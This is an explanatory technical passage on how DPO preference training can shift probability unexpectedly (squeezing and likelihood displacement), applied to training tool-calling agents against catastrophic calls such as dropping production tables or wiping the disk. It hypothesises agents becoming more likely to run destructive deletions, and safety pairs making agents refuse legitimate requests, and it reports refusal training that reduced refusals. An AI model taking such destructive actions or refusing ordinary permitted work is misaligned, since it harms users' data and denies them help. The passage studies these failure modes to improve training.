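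These results fit the squeezing account well, but they don't isolate the effect of squeezing. Ordinary fine-tuning also sharpens the distributions, though more slowly, and DPO always pushes the chosen response up while pushing the rejected one down. The proofs cover one softmax with fixed features, whereas a language model uses thousands of related softmaxes and its features change during training. The language-model results are therefore best read as consistent with the proofs rather than as further cases of them.

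### The replication on Pythia-410M

In the plain DPO run described earlier, Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M for 5 epochs on about 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. The chosen responses lost 11.90 nats, the rejected responses lost 26.35, and the greedy continuation gained 5.85. The direction matches Ren and Sutherland's result, but the gain is much smaller than their 50 nats.

The paper's figures for all other outputs are harder to interpret. The text gives a loss of 24.76 nats for "the remainder of the distribution", while the table gives 27.55 for "others". An appendix defines the table's figure as the average change in log-probability over unrelated or corrupted responses, such as answers to other prompts, random sentences and shuffled words. The paper doesn't separately define the 24.76 figure.

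The drop of 24.76 nats can hardly refer to the total probability of all remaining responses. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the greedy tokens had a summed log-probability of −63 at the end, so the most likely tokens together account for a tiny share of the probability of all possible responses. If everything else had lost 24.76 nats, a factor of more than 50 billion, the probabilities could no longer sum to one. The figure seems most likely to be an average over a second, slightly different set of probe texts.

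On that reading, unrelated text still lost about as much log-probability as the rejected responses that DPO was pushing down. Part of the reason may be that shuffled words contain many improbable tokens. By the cut-off formula, each token well below the cut-off loses roughly the same number of nats however unlikely it already is, so a text full of such tokens has a large total loss. A drop of 27 nats in a shuffled sentence that the model would never sample has no practical effect by itself. The loss for well-formed alternatives would be more informative, but the average combines both kinds of text.

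The size of the effect also varies a lot. Under plain DPO, chosen responses lost 11.90 nats in the paper's main results but 4.84 in an appendix, for what the paper describes as the same training budget. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The spread across models is wider. Rejected responses lost 30.47 nats on Qwen-0.5B and 10.45 on Qwen1.5-7B, but only 0.88 on LLaMA-7B. Chosen responses on the Anthropic data lost 6.24 nats on Qwen1.5-7B and 0.06 on LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback LLaMA-7B's chosen responses gained 1.13. The two 7B models are about the same size and had similar training, so size alone does not predict how much squeezing to expect.

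### What an agent's greedy continuation could be

The squeezing effect raises the probability of whatever output was already most likely, whether or not it is safe. Ren and Sutherland warn that this need not be a response anyone prefers. For a tool-calling agent, the result depends on what the agent would have done before DPO.

In the favourable case, the chosen call already has the most likely next token at every position, so it is also the greedy continuation. Pushing down the rejected call then concentrates probability on the chosen call, which makes the agent more consistent. This case is plausible for routine requests, and it would help explain why training on absurd rejected calls can look harmless.

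The effect could be harmful in other cases, such as when an agent tends to act before gathering information, as Plaut's models did on ToolEmu. Suppose the agent runs the deletion immediately 70% of the time, asks which database the user means 20% of the time, and lists the tables first in most of the remainder. If the push against an unlikely shell command carries over to this decision with the same ranking, the immediate deletion would become more common, and the question and the check rarer. Training on the pair would then make the agent less careful on a request unrelated to the rejected command. This is a prediction from the formula, and neither group tested anything like it.

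The greedy continuation could also repeat earlier text. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing contributes to the loops of repeated phrases that chat models sometimes produce after preference training, because a sharper distribution makes them easier to sample. Mouiche and Bahi show a DPO completion that repeats the word "flat" more than 50 times. But they also found loops with their own method, and they attribute the loops in both cases to the small training budget. An agent might similarly repeat a failed call because the earlier call is still in its context.

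It is uncertain how far these measurements apply to other training setups. Ren acknowledges that the validation covers medium-sized datasets and models of roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The 50-nat rise took 8 epochs on 5,000 pairs, and fewer passes would give the effect less time to build up. Ren and Sutherland also point out that DPO usually uses a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, which weakens the effect.

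The rejected responses in the chat datasets also differ from the remote call. They are ordinary answers that a rater liked slightly less, often with improbable wording throughout, so a long response can push from dozens of positions at once. In the remote call, nearly all the push after the calls diverge comes from two tokens, `rm` and the root of the file system. A catastrophic call might therefore squeeze very hard at a couple of positions that the agent rarely visits, but disturb other positions less than a chat response does. The pushes from thousands of similar calls in a dataset could add up, though later pairs would start out partly saturated.

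## Why the chosen response can lose probability too

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the drop in the chosen response's probability during DPO "likelihood displacement". By their definition, it has occurred if both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses are lower after training than before. They apply the same test to single pairs. Mouiche and Bahi's run on Pythia-410M is a clear case, since the chosen responses lost 11.90 nats.

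The consequences depend on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the staging example, the chosen call could lose probability to the same query with a line break moved, which is harmless, or to `DELETE FROM sessions` with no condition. The chosen call's log-probability could fall equally far in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from that number alone.

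Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable. Earlier papers reported that DPO worsened results in mathematics, and Razin and colleagues count this as catastrophic displacement because a mathematics problem has few correct answers. Tool calls are probably closer to mathematics, since most changes to a database name or a condition make the call wrong.

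### A fall that free logits cannot produce

In the calculation with free logits, the chosen token cannot lose probability at the first position where the two responses differ, because its change there, s · (1 − p_c + p_r), is never negative.

Razin and colleagues prove the same for a more realistic model. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and its output layer computes the logits from that vector. If training changes only the output layer, and the data consist of one prompt with two single-token answers, the chosen answer's probability never falls. Ren and Sutherland had suggested that squeezing causes displacement, and their analysis also kept the hidden embeddings fixed. Razin and colleagues therefore conclude that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation.

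This setting leaves out two features of real training. Training also changes the hidden embedding, which affects the logits of all tokens at once. Responses also contain many tokens, and the same weights produce the predictions at every position.

A condition from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, covers both. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. One small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by about

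```
chosen:     s · (|g_c|² − g_c · g_r)
rejected:   s · (g_c · g_r − |g_r|²)
```

The dot product of the chosen and rejected gradients, g_c · g_r, measures how much a step that raises one response's probability also raises the other's. The chosen response loses probability when this dot product exceeds |g_c|². That requires the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one and to point in a sufficiently similar direction.

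If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can gain probability instead. In safety training, this would mean that the catastrophic call becomes more likely even as the loss decreases. Yuan and colleagues saw both probabilities rise in some cases and fall in others on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They report that the rejected gradient is often longer, which makes both probabilities fall.

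When the rejected call is improbable, its gradient is likely to be long. By the squared-length formula, the logit gradient at a very improbable token can be about 100 times as long as at a token with a probability of 0.99. If that ratio held for whole responses and all parameters, a cosine of just over 0.01 between the rejected and chosen gradients would be enough to lower the chosen response's probability. The probability would fall slowly at first, though, because a short chosen gradient also makes the chosen log-probability respond weakly to any step.

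### Earlier explanations and a test with one prompt

Razin and colleagues summarize three explanations for displacement from earlier in 2024. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, in *Smaug*, found in controlled settings that pairs differing by only a few edits could cause it. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, also blamed similar responses, along with many training pairs and limited model capacity. Rafailov and colleagues, in a follow-up to their DPO paper, pointed to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

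To test whether displacement occurs without any such complication, Razin and colleagues reduced the task to a single prompt with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. They first fine-tuned three models on the chosen answers for one epoch. For each pair of answers, they then ran DPO separately on ten randomly chosen prompts, for 100 steps each with β at 0.1. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left at least five for each pair.

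| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

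The drops in the chosen answer's probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. When the two answers were opposites, most of the notable gains went to variants of the chosen token, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. The opposite answer also gained when the two answers were close in meaning. For example, a model trained with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

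The table gives the chosen token's probability before and after its largest fall between any two steps of a run. Those steps need not be the first and last, so the token may have recovered some of its probability by step 100. The falls are still too large to dismiss, and similar ones occurred in models without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

These results show that displacement doesn't require many training pairs, long responses or prior fine-tuning. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, since a model with 8 billion parameters can surely learn one answer to one question. Any of these factors could still make displacement worse. The results are also consistent with the idea that similarity between the chosen and rejected responses causes displacement, which Razin and colleagues developed into a precise theory.

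In the two Llama runs, the chosen token started at a probability of 0.98 or 0.99, so the rejected token's probability was at most 0.02. An improbable rejected answer can therefore still lower the probability of the chosen one. But Gemma-2B's "Yes" also started at 0.99 and fell by only 0.22, so some other property of the models must affect the size of the drop.

### How the hidden embedding moves

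The output layer stores one vector per token, called the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding W and the hidden embedding h:

```
logit of token z = W_z · h
```

Razin and colleagues treat h as a parameter that training can adjust directly. This simplifies a real model, where h is the result of all the earlier layers, but it keeps the relevant feature that changing h changes every token's logit.

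For single-token responses, the calculation has three steps:

1. DPO wants W_c · h to grow relative to W_r · h, so it moves h in the direction W_c − W_r.
2. Each token's logit then changes by s · W_z · (W_c − W_r). For the chosen token this is s · (|W_c|² − W_c · W_r), which is small or even negative if the two unembeddings point the same way.
3. Each token's log-probability changes by its logit change minus the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities. The chosen token loses probability if its logit rises by less than the average.

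The tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings point along W_c − W_r, a direction that can be quite different from W_c. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and subtracting one unembedding from the other removes much of what they share. The remainder may have little to do with refusing, and the unembedding of "Yes" may point along it. For the models and pairs in the table, Razin and colleagues found that the part of W_c − W_r perpendicular to W_c was longer than the part parallel to it. This explains how the opposite answer can gain, but it doesn't predict for which pairs it will.

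A case with two-dimensional vectors shows how the probabilities enter. Take these three unembeddings and train only h:

```
chosen     W_c = ( 1, 1)
rejected   W_r = ( 2, 0)
third      W_t = (−1, 1)
```

The embedding moves along W_c − W_r = (−1, 1). The third token's logit rises by 2s and the rejected token's falls by 2s. The chosen token's logit doesn't change at all, because |W_c|² and W_c · W_r are both 2. The average logit change is 2s · (p_t − p_r), so the chosen log-probability changes by

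```
s · (2p_r − 2p_t)
```

The table gives the change in each token's log-probability, in units of s, for two sets of starting probabilities:

| Probabilities (chosen, rejected, third) | Chosen | Rejected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, near 0, 0.2 | −0.4 | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +0.2 | −1.8 | +2.2 |

In the first row, the rejected token has almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the third token's gain has to come from the chosen token. In the second row, the rejected token starts with enough probability for both of the other tokens to gain from its decrease. In this setup, the chosen response therefore loses more probability when the rejected token is improbable.

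The example holds the output layer fixed. Training that layer too adds (1 − p_c + p_r) · |h|² to the chosen token's change, which is the gain that free logits would produce. In the first row this gain is 0.2 · |h|², which outweighs the loss of 0.4 once |h|² exceeds 2. With only two dimensions, h has to be much longer than that to make the rejected token nearly impossible, so training both layers at equal rates would reverse the result. Real networks, however, have thousands of dimensions, and every layer below the output can move h. The falls in the one-prompt experiment suggest that the effect of moving h can outweigh the output layer's gain in practice, but an improbable rejected token does not guarantee that it will.

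### Responses with many tokens

With longer responses, the output layer itself can cause displacement, because every position uses it. Razin and colleagues derive the extra terms for a chosen response with positions k and a rejected response with positions j:

```
+ sum over k, k' of   a(k, k') · (h_k · h_k')
− sum over k, j of    b(k, j) · (h_k · h_j)
```

The first sum contains the chosen response's effect on itself, and the second contains the rejected response's effect on the chosen one. Each coefficient is the dot product of two vectors of the form e − p, one from each position. This is Ren and Sutherland's carry-over formula when only the last layer trains, with h_k · h_j as the similarity between positions.

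Squeezing is still a possible cause, because the proof that it cannot lower the chosen response's probability covers only a single position. At a position that occurs only in the rejected response, no chosen token counteracts the squeezing, and the effect can carry over to the chosen response even if the hidden embeddings are fixed.

Suppose the rejected call is this one:

```
run_sql(database="production",
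        query="DROP TABLE sessions CASCADE")
```

After `DROP TABLE sessions`, the agent would almost always close the quotation marks, so pushing down CASCADE raises the logit of the closing mark. In the chosen call, after `DELETE FROM sessions`, the agent writes WHERE with a probability of 0.70 and closes the quotation marks with a probability of 0.30. Let h be the hidden embedding at this point in the chosen call and h' the one before CASCADE. Counting only these two positions, the log-probability of WHERE changes by

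```
s · (0.18 · |h|² − 0.30 · h · h')
```

WHERE loses probability once h · h' exceeds 60% of |h|². That probability moves to the closing quotation mark, which ends the query without a WHERE clause, so the query deletes every session. The displacement would then be catastrophic, even though DPO was lowering the probability of a destructive call that the agent hardly ever makes.

If WHERE had started at 0.99 instead, the threshold would drop to 2%, but the downward push would be only one thirtieth as strong. A chosen call that the agent already makes reliably therefore starts losing probability more easily, but loses it more slowly.

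Other pairs in the dataset also affect the chosen response through the same layer. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that training on another pair can lower a chosen token's probability even if that token appears nowhere in the other pair. This happens when the two pairs' prompts have similar hidden embeddings and, after the first pair's prompt, the other pair's chosen token is more likely than its rejected one. The second condition should hold for almost any pair with a catastrophic rejected token, since that token is improbable after any prompt. The effect is proportional to the gap between the two probabilities, so it's weak if the other pair's chosen token is also unlikely after the first pair's prompt.

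### The CHES score

Computing all the coefficients for every pair of positions would be cumbersome. Razin and colleagues found that on average over 69% of them were positive across three models and two datasets, and simplified the formula by setting them all to one. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

```
CHES = H_c · H_r − |H_c|²
```

H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c. For example, if H_c is (2, 1) and H_r is (3, 2), the score is 8 − 5 = 3. If H_r is (1, 1), it is 3 − 5 = −2. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

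They tested the prediction by ranking the pairs in a chat dataset by their scores. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell, in every model. Chosen responses lost a great deal of probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained some in the lowest-scoring ones. Results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

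Edit distance, the measure that Pal and colleagues had proposed, did not identify the pairs in ordinary chat data that lower the chosen response's probability. When the pairs were ranked by edit distance, chosen responses gained probability at almost every point in the ranking, and the few falls were minor. Ranking by the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings failed in the same way. Edit distance may matter when two responses differ by a few characters, as in Pal and colleagues' controlled settings.

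The score also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Part of the score's success may therefore come from long rejected responses having more tokens that can lower the chosen response's probability. Razin and colleagues also define a version that divides by the lengths, which they use to select data.

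The simplification is a drawback for catastrophic tool calls because it removes the model's probabilities from the formula. Those probabilities appear only in the coefficients, which are set to one. The CHES score therefore measures how similar the model's representations of two calls are, but not how likely the model was to make either call. This hardly seems to matter on chat data, but Razin and colleagues did not test the score on tool calls or on pairs whose rejected side has a probability near zero throughout.

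### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same paper contains troubling evidence of displacement in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They used 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and trained on 85% of those.

The pairs were on-policy, meaning that both responses to each prompt were sampled from the model about to be trained. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. If both responses were of the same kind, a separate reward model chose the preferred one. Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals.

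After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the held-out prompts. The chosen responses lost probability, some of which went to answers that complied. The trainers were not trying to make the models more helpful, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain the drop.

Most of these pairs resemble the example of preferring "No" to "Never", since they teach the model to prefer one refusal to another. Which response was preferred seems to have mattered little, because the results were similar when Razin and colleagues broke ties at random instead of using the reward model.

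They also trained on the two kinds of tied pair separately. Pairs of two refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did pairs of two harmful answers. The second result is hard to explain if probability simply moves to the opposite of whatever the pair contains, because the models should then have refused more often. Perhaps the probability went to other harmful answers. The theory gives a formula for the change in any particular response's probability, but Razin and colleagues say it is hard to tell from the formula which kinds of response will generally become more likely.

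The study shows that sampling pairs from the model itself does not prevent displacement. On-policy sampling can make it more likely, because a model that strongly favors one kind of response tends to produce two of that kind.

Razin and colleagues also trained on off-policy pairs, each containing a refusal and a harmful answer, written by various other models and labelled by people. The chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not fall. This is encouraging for hand-written safety data, although the better result is more likely due to the contrast within the pairs than to their source. Every off-policy pair contrasted a refusal with compliance, whereas most on-policy pairs did not. Filtering the on-policy data by CHES score or adding a supervised term also prevented the drop, and filtering raised refusal rates more.

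### Later work on where the probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* leaves open which responses gain probability in general, and two papers from 2025 offer partial answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* examines single training steps on responses written by GPT-4o. A step on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, while the probability of unrelated responses hardly changed. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it as a possible cause of displacement. This is plausible if spillover also occurs when training lowers the probability of the rejected response, so that similar responses, including the chosen one, become less likely too.

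Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same condition as Yuan and colleagues and track it while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The difference |g_c|² − g_c · g_r started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell. Ren and Sutherland had seen the same rise and fall in several models. A short run can therefore end before displacement becomes visible.

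Jian and colleagues also state a theorem that when the chosen response loses probability, most of that probability goes to the response that was already the most likely. This is not true in general. Suppose the two-dimensional example has a fourth token with the unembedding (2, 1), and the probabilities are 0.34 for the chosen token, 0.38 for the fourth, 0.28 for the third and almost nothing for the rejected one. A step on h then lowers the probability of both the chosen token and the fourth, which was the most likely, and only the third token gains.

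Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a response outside the pair can gain probability even when the chosen response does not lose any. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and built pairs from correct and incorrect answers the model was likely to give, leaving out its single most likely answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but the probability of the omitted answer also rose.

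### What the loss permits

Displacement happens through shared parameters, and the DPO loss doesn't prevent it because it depends only on the margin. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace this to the objective behind DPO, which penalizes movement away from the reference model over all possible responses. They prove that an objective that penalizes movement only on the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss.

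The two objectives can have very different best policies. If a response's probability changes by a factor t, its contribution to the penalty is proportional to t · log t, which reaches its minimum, a negative value, at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Under the original objective, cutting one response to that level forces others to rise, which adds to the penalty. The restricted objective doesn't penalize responses outside the pair, so they can rise without adding to it. If one of them has at least as high a reward as both responses in the pair, the best policy gives the chosen and rejected responses at most 37% of their original probability.

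That condition is easy to meet for tool calls, because the chosen call with an extra space would probably earn the same reward. The result doesn't imply that DPO will end up at such a policy, since the original objective fits the same loss.

Researchers still connect displacement mainly with similar pairs, but they measure similarity in different ways. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues call a pair noisy if its two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, and they train on noisy pairs with a separate method. By that measure, a pair with a catastrophic tool call is far from noisy, because the chosen call is millions or billions of times more likely than the rejected one. The same pair could still be highly similar by its CHES score if the model represents the two calls in nearly the same way.

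## Near-miss and remote catastrophic calls compared

The squeezing account and the similarity account seem to conflict on which catastrophic call is worse to train on. Squeezing grows stronger as the rejected response becomes less likely, so the remote call, with a probability of one in ten billion, would be worse. Under the similarity account, from Razin and colleagues, the chosen response loses more probability when the two responses are more alike, so the near-miss call would be worse.

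The two accounts are mostly compatible because they concern different outcomes. Squeezing affects every output other than the rejected one, including what the agent does on unrelated requests, while the similarity theory is about the chosen response in the same pair. Ren and Sutherland's formula for a DPO step also keeps likelihood and similarity in separate terms, and they think Razin and colleagues' conclusions align well with their own.

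### Two dimensions, four calls

The table gives one rejected call for each combination, always for the request to clear old sessions from staging. The predictions follow from each account alone.

| | Similar to the chosen call | Unlike the chosen call |
|---|---|---|
| Likely under the policy | `run_sql(database="staging", query="DELETE FROM sessions")`. Squeezing: weak. Similarity theory: the chosen call loses probability. | `run_shell(command="./clear_sessions.sh")`, a script that deletes every session. Squeezing: weak. Similarity theory: the chosen call holds steady or gains. |
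| Unlikely under the policy | The near-miss call on production. Squeezing: strong. Similarity theory: the chosen call loses probability. | The remote call, `rm -rf` on the root. Squeezing: strong. Similarity theory: the chosen call holds steady or gains. |

The top row applies only to an agent with bad habits. An agent that includes a WHERE clause only 70% of the time often makes the top-left call. The top-right call fits an agent that usually prefers the project's own scripts.

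Both catastrophic calls are in the bottom row, where the difference in their likelihood hardly matters because squeezing has already levelled off at a probability of 0.001. The effect of similarity does not level off in this way, and anywhere from almost none to almost all of the push may carry over to the chosen call. For a trainer choosing between near-miss and remote calls, the useful comparison is therefore how similar the positions are and which tokens receive the push, not the likelihood of the whole call.

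The CHES score, Razin and colleagues' measure of similarity, can mislead in this comparison because it depends on length. Suppose every pair of hidden embeddings had the same positive dot product d. The score would then be d · n_c · (n_r − n_c), where n_c and n_r are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. With a chosen call of 30 tokens, a near-miss call of 15 tokens would score −450d and a destructive shell script of 60 tokens would score +900d. The near-miss call would look safe and the script risky only because of their lengths. The length-normalized version gives zero for both, so only differences in the embeddings would separate them.

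### The near-miss call, token by token

The rest of this comparison, up to the experiments, consists of predictions made by applying the formulas from the previous sections to invented probabilities. These predictions are not based on measurements of tool calls.

| Part of the near-miss call | Agent's probability | What the DPO step does there |
|---|---|---|
| `run_sql(database="` | Irrelevant | Nothing, because the two pushes cancel |
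| `production` | 0.001 | Raises "staging" and lowers "production" |
| `", query="DELETE FROM sessions` | Close to 1 | Almost nothing |
| Closing quotation mark | 0.05 | Lowers the closing mark and raises WHERE |

In the shared opening, both responses have the same tokens after the same prefix, so their gradients are equal and cancel exactly when DPO subtracts one from the other.

The model chooses between "staging" and "production" from one distribution when it generates the database name. "Staging" can lose probability at that point only if training moves the hidden embedding. The contrast resembles Yes against No more than No against Never, since the two names belong to one category but have opposite consequences. Any probability that other tokens gain may therefore go mostly to variants of "staging", which are more harmful in a tool call than variants of "Yes" are in a chat. "Staging"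 with a capital letter may name no database, and the call would then fail. Another non-production name, such as "dev", could also gain probability, and an agent that chose it would delete sessions from the wrong database.

The syntax after the name is the same in both calls but follows different prefixes, so the pushes don't cancel exactly. They are still tiny, because the model is nearly certain of these tokens. The CHES score gives a nearly certain token the same weight as an improbable one, so long stretches of shared formatting can dominate the score while contributing almost nothing to the update.

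The end of the query is where a near-miss call can help. After `DELETE FROM sessions` on production, the agent would write WHERE with a probability of 0.95, and the near-miss call closes the quotation marks instead. Pushing down the closing mark raises WHERE, which is also what the chosen call needs on staging, where WHERE has a probability of 0.70. With h as the hidden embedding at this point in the chosen call and h' as the one in the near-miss call, training the output layer changes the log-probability of WHERE on staging by

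```
s · (0.18 · |h|² + 0.57 · h · h')
```

If h · h' is 90% of |h|², the total is nearly four times what the chosen response would contribute alone. For the same token, the earlier `DROP TABLE sessions CASCADE` example gave 0.18 · |h|² − 0.30 · h · h', which is negative at the same similarity, so WHERE becomes less likely.

Both rejected calls target production through the same tool, and both are disastrous. As similarity increases, the first call helps the WHERE condition more and the second hurts it more. Similarity determines how strongly a rejected call affects the chosen one, and the individual tokens determine the direction of that effect. The CHES score doesn't measure direction, so it can't distinguish these cases. For short calls with only a few uncertain tokens, a trainer could work out the signs of the effects by hand.

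### The remote call

The remote call diverges from the chosen call at the tool name, so the two share at most the `run_` prefix of that name. There, the upward push on the chosen token offsets the squeezing. The other two improbable tokens, `rm` and the root of the file system, are at rejected-only positions, where no chosen token is pushed up to offset the squeezing.

This should have little effect on the chosen call's later tokens, because an SQL query and a shell command are different contexts. It should mostly make other shell commands more likely. Suppose this agent usually writes `psql`, a command-line client for PostgreSQL, when it opens the shell during a database task. Lowering the probability of `rm` makes `psql` even more likely. This is harmless if the agent then connects to staging, but the pair contains no information about which database to use.

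Training could also make the agent less likely to use `rm` when it should. If the agent correctly starts with `rm` 90% of the time when asked to remove an old build directory, lowering the logit of `rm` by 3 relative to the alternatives would cut that to 31%. For that to happen, between a fifth and a third of the 17-nat push calculated earlier would have to carry over to this request, depending on whether the alternatives also gain. A single pair may not have that much effect, but the effects would add up over a dataset with thousands of `rm` calls on the rejected side and none on the chosen side.

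The gradient at the tool name has a similar side effect. It raises the probability of the database tool and lowers that of the shell tool at the point where the agent picks a tool, which it does on many requests. An agent trained on many such pairs might use SQL for tasks it should do in the shell.

### A written refusal as the chosen response

In some safety pairs, the chosen response contains no tool call. For example, the prompt includes a request to wipe the disk, either from the user or from a malicious instruction in a file. The chosen response is a one-sentence refusal, and the rejected response is the remote catastrophic call. The two diverge at the first token, where the agent either begins ordinary text or writes the marker that opens a tool call.

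The call has the same text here, but its tokens have different probabilities. Once the agent has opened a call in answer to this request, the shell tool, `rm` and the root directory are all fairly predictable, because the user asked for them. Nearly all the improbability is in the opening marker, which might have a probability of 0.01. If the refusal is already in the agent's own words and its probability has little room to rise, nearly all of the margin has to come from that marker. At a margin of 50 nats, the marker's log-probability would fall by almost 50, compared with 17 for each improbable token in the staging example. It would fall less if the refusal were worded unusually, because a rise in the refusal's probability would supply part of the margin.

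An agent chooses between text and a tool call at every turn, including on harmless requests. Suppose it opens a call 95% of the time when a user asks it to clear old staging sessions. If the logit of the marker that opens a call falls by 3 relative to text, the rate drops to 49%, and the rest of the time the agent explains, asks a question or refuses. Only 6% to 12% of the push from training would have to carry over to these requests to cause that drop. The main risk of these pairs is therefore that the agent refuses legitimate requests, and this risk seems larger than the risk that the refusal itself loses probability.

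In the off-policy refusal pairs of Razin and colleagues, the chosen responses gained probability, which supports the second half of that judgement. Pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer also tend to have lower length-normalized CHES scores than pairs whose two responses are of the same type. But the reported refusal rates are for unsafe requests, so they don't measure unnecessary refusals.

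Yin and colleagues added pairs to discourage needless refusals, and these work against this side effect. Ordinary tool use still got somewhat worse, which fits the prediction but doesn't show what caused the decline.

### Varying the source of each response

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2024) compared all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses. The combination closest to training with a hand-written catastrophic call is an on-policy chosen response with an off-policy rejected one.

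Yan and colleagues began with a toy model, a small network that picks among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses serve as chosen, four serve as rejected, and two never appear in the data. An initial probability of 0.12 represents an on-policy response, and 0.02 an off-policy one. When the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to the two unseen responses. They report that this was the mildest of the four cases.

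If all eight trained responses in the toy model start at probability 0.02, the two unseen ones must start with 0.84 between them. The off-policy case therefore combines an unlikely rejected response with a distribution already concentrated outside the pair, and both strengthen squeezing. Each response is a single category with no wording, so the toy model can't be used to test the effect of shared text.

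For the main experiment, they trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on 5,826 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The on-policy pairs came from eight samples per problem, of which GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. Off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on 2,000 problems from MATH, the source of the training prompts, and 1,072 from another benchmark, SuperCLUE-Math. These are the results for the 13B model, with log-probabilities as average changes per token and scores as the share of solutions with full marks:

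| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | | 6.0% | 46.3% |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 7.9% | 52.8% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 3.2% | 39.5% |

The chosen responses lost probability only when both responses came from Baichuan2. The 33B model showed the same pattern, though its loss was only 0.003 nats per token. The chosen responses gained probability in the rows with Qwen's responses, so an unlikely rejected response does not seem to be enough to lower the chosen one's probability. The similarity theory fits better, since two solutions by one model probably resemble each other more than solutions by two different authors. Yan and colleagues did not measure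 similarity, so this is an inference from the responses' sources.

The accuracy scores support the squeezing account, at least for the 13B model. With Baichuan2's solutions as the chosen responses, switching the rejected ones from Baichuan2's to Qwen's turned a gain on SuperCLUE-Math into a five-point drop. The chosen responses were becoming more likely in that run, so the damage was elsewhere in the model's output, as squeezing would predict. Another, simpler explanation is that when the chosen and rejected solutions come from different models, the policy can reduce the loss by learning to tell their styles apart, which doesn't improve its mathematics.

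Results from the 33B model make both readings less certain. All four versions scored between 28.2% and 29.9% on MATH, up from 25.7%, and with 2,000 problems the differences between them are within sampling error. On SuperCLUE-Math, the fully on-policy and fully off-policy versions tied at 80.2%, while the mixed versions fell to 72.2% and 74.8% from a starting score of 79.5%. Neither reading explains why mixing sources should be worse than using off-policy responses on both sides. Style may explain it, since only the mixed pairs consistently have the model's own writing on just one side.

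One result carries over well to the subject here. When the 33B model was trained with its own solutions as chosen and Qwen's as rejected, the log-probability of the chosen solutions rose by 0.002 nats per token, while that of the rejected solutions fell by 0.313. The fall accounted for over 99% of the per-token margin. The calculation with free logits predicted this for a chosen response that the model already tends to write.

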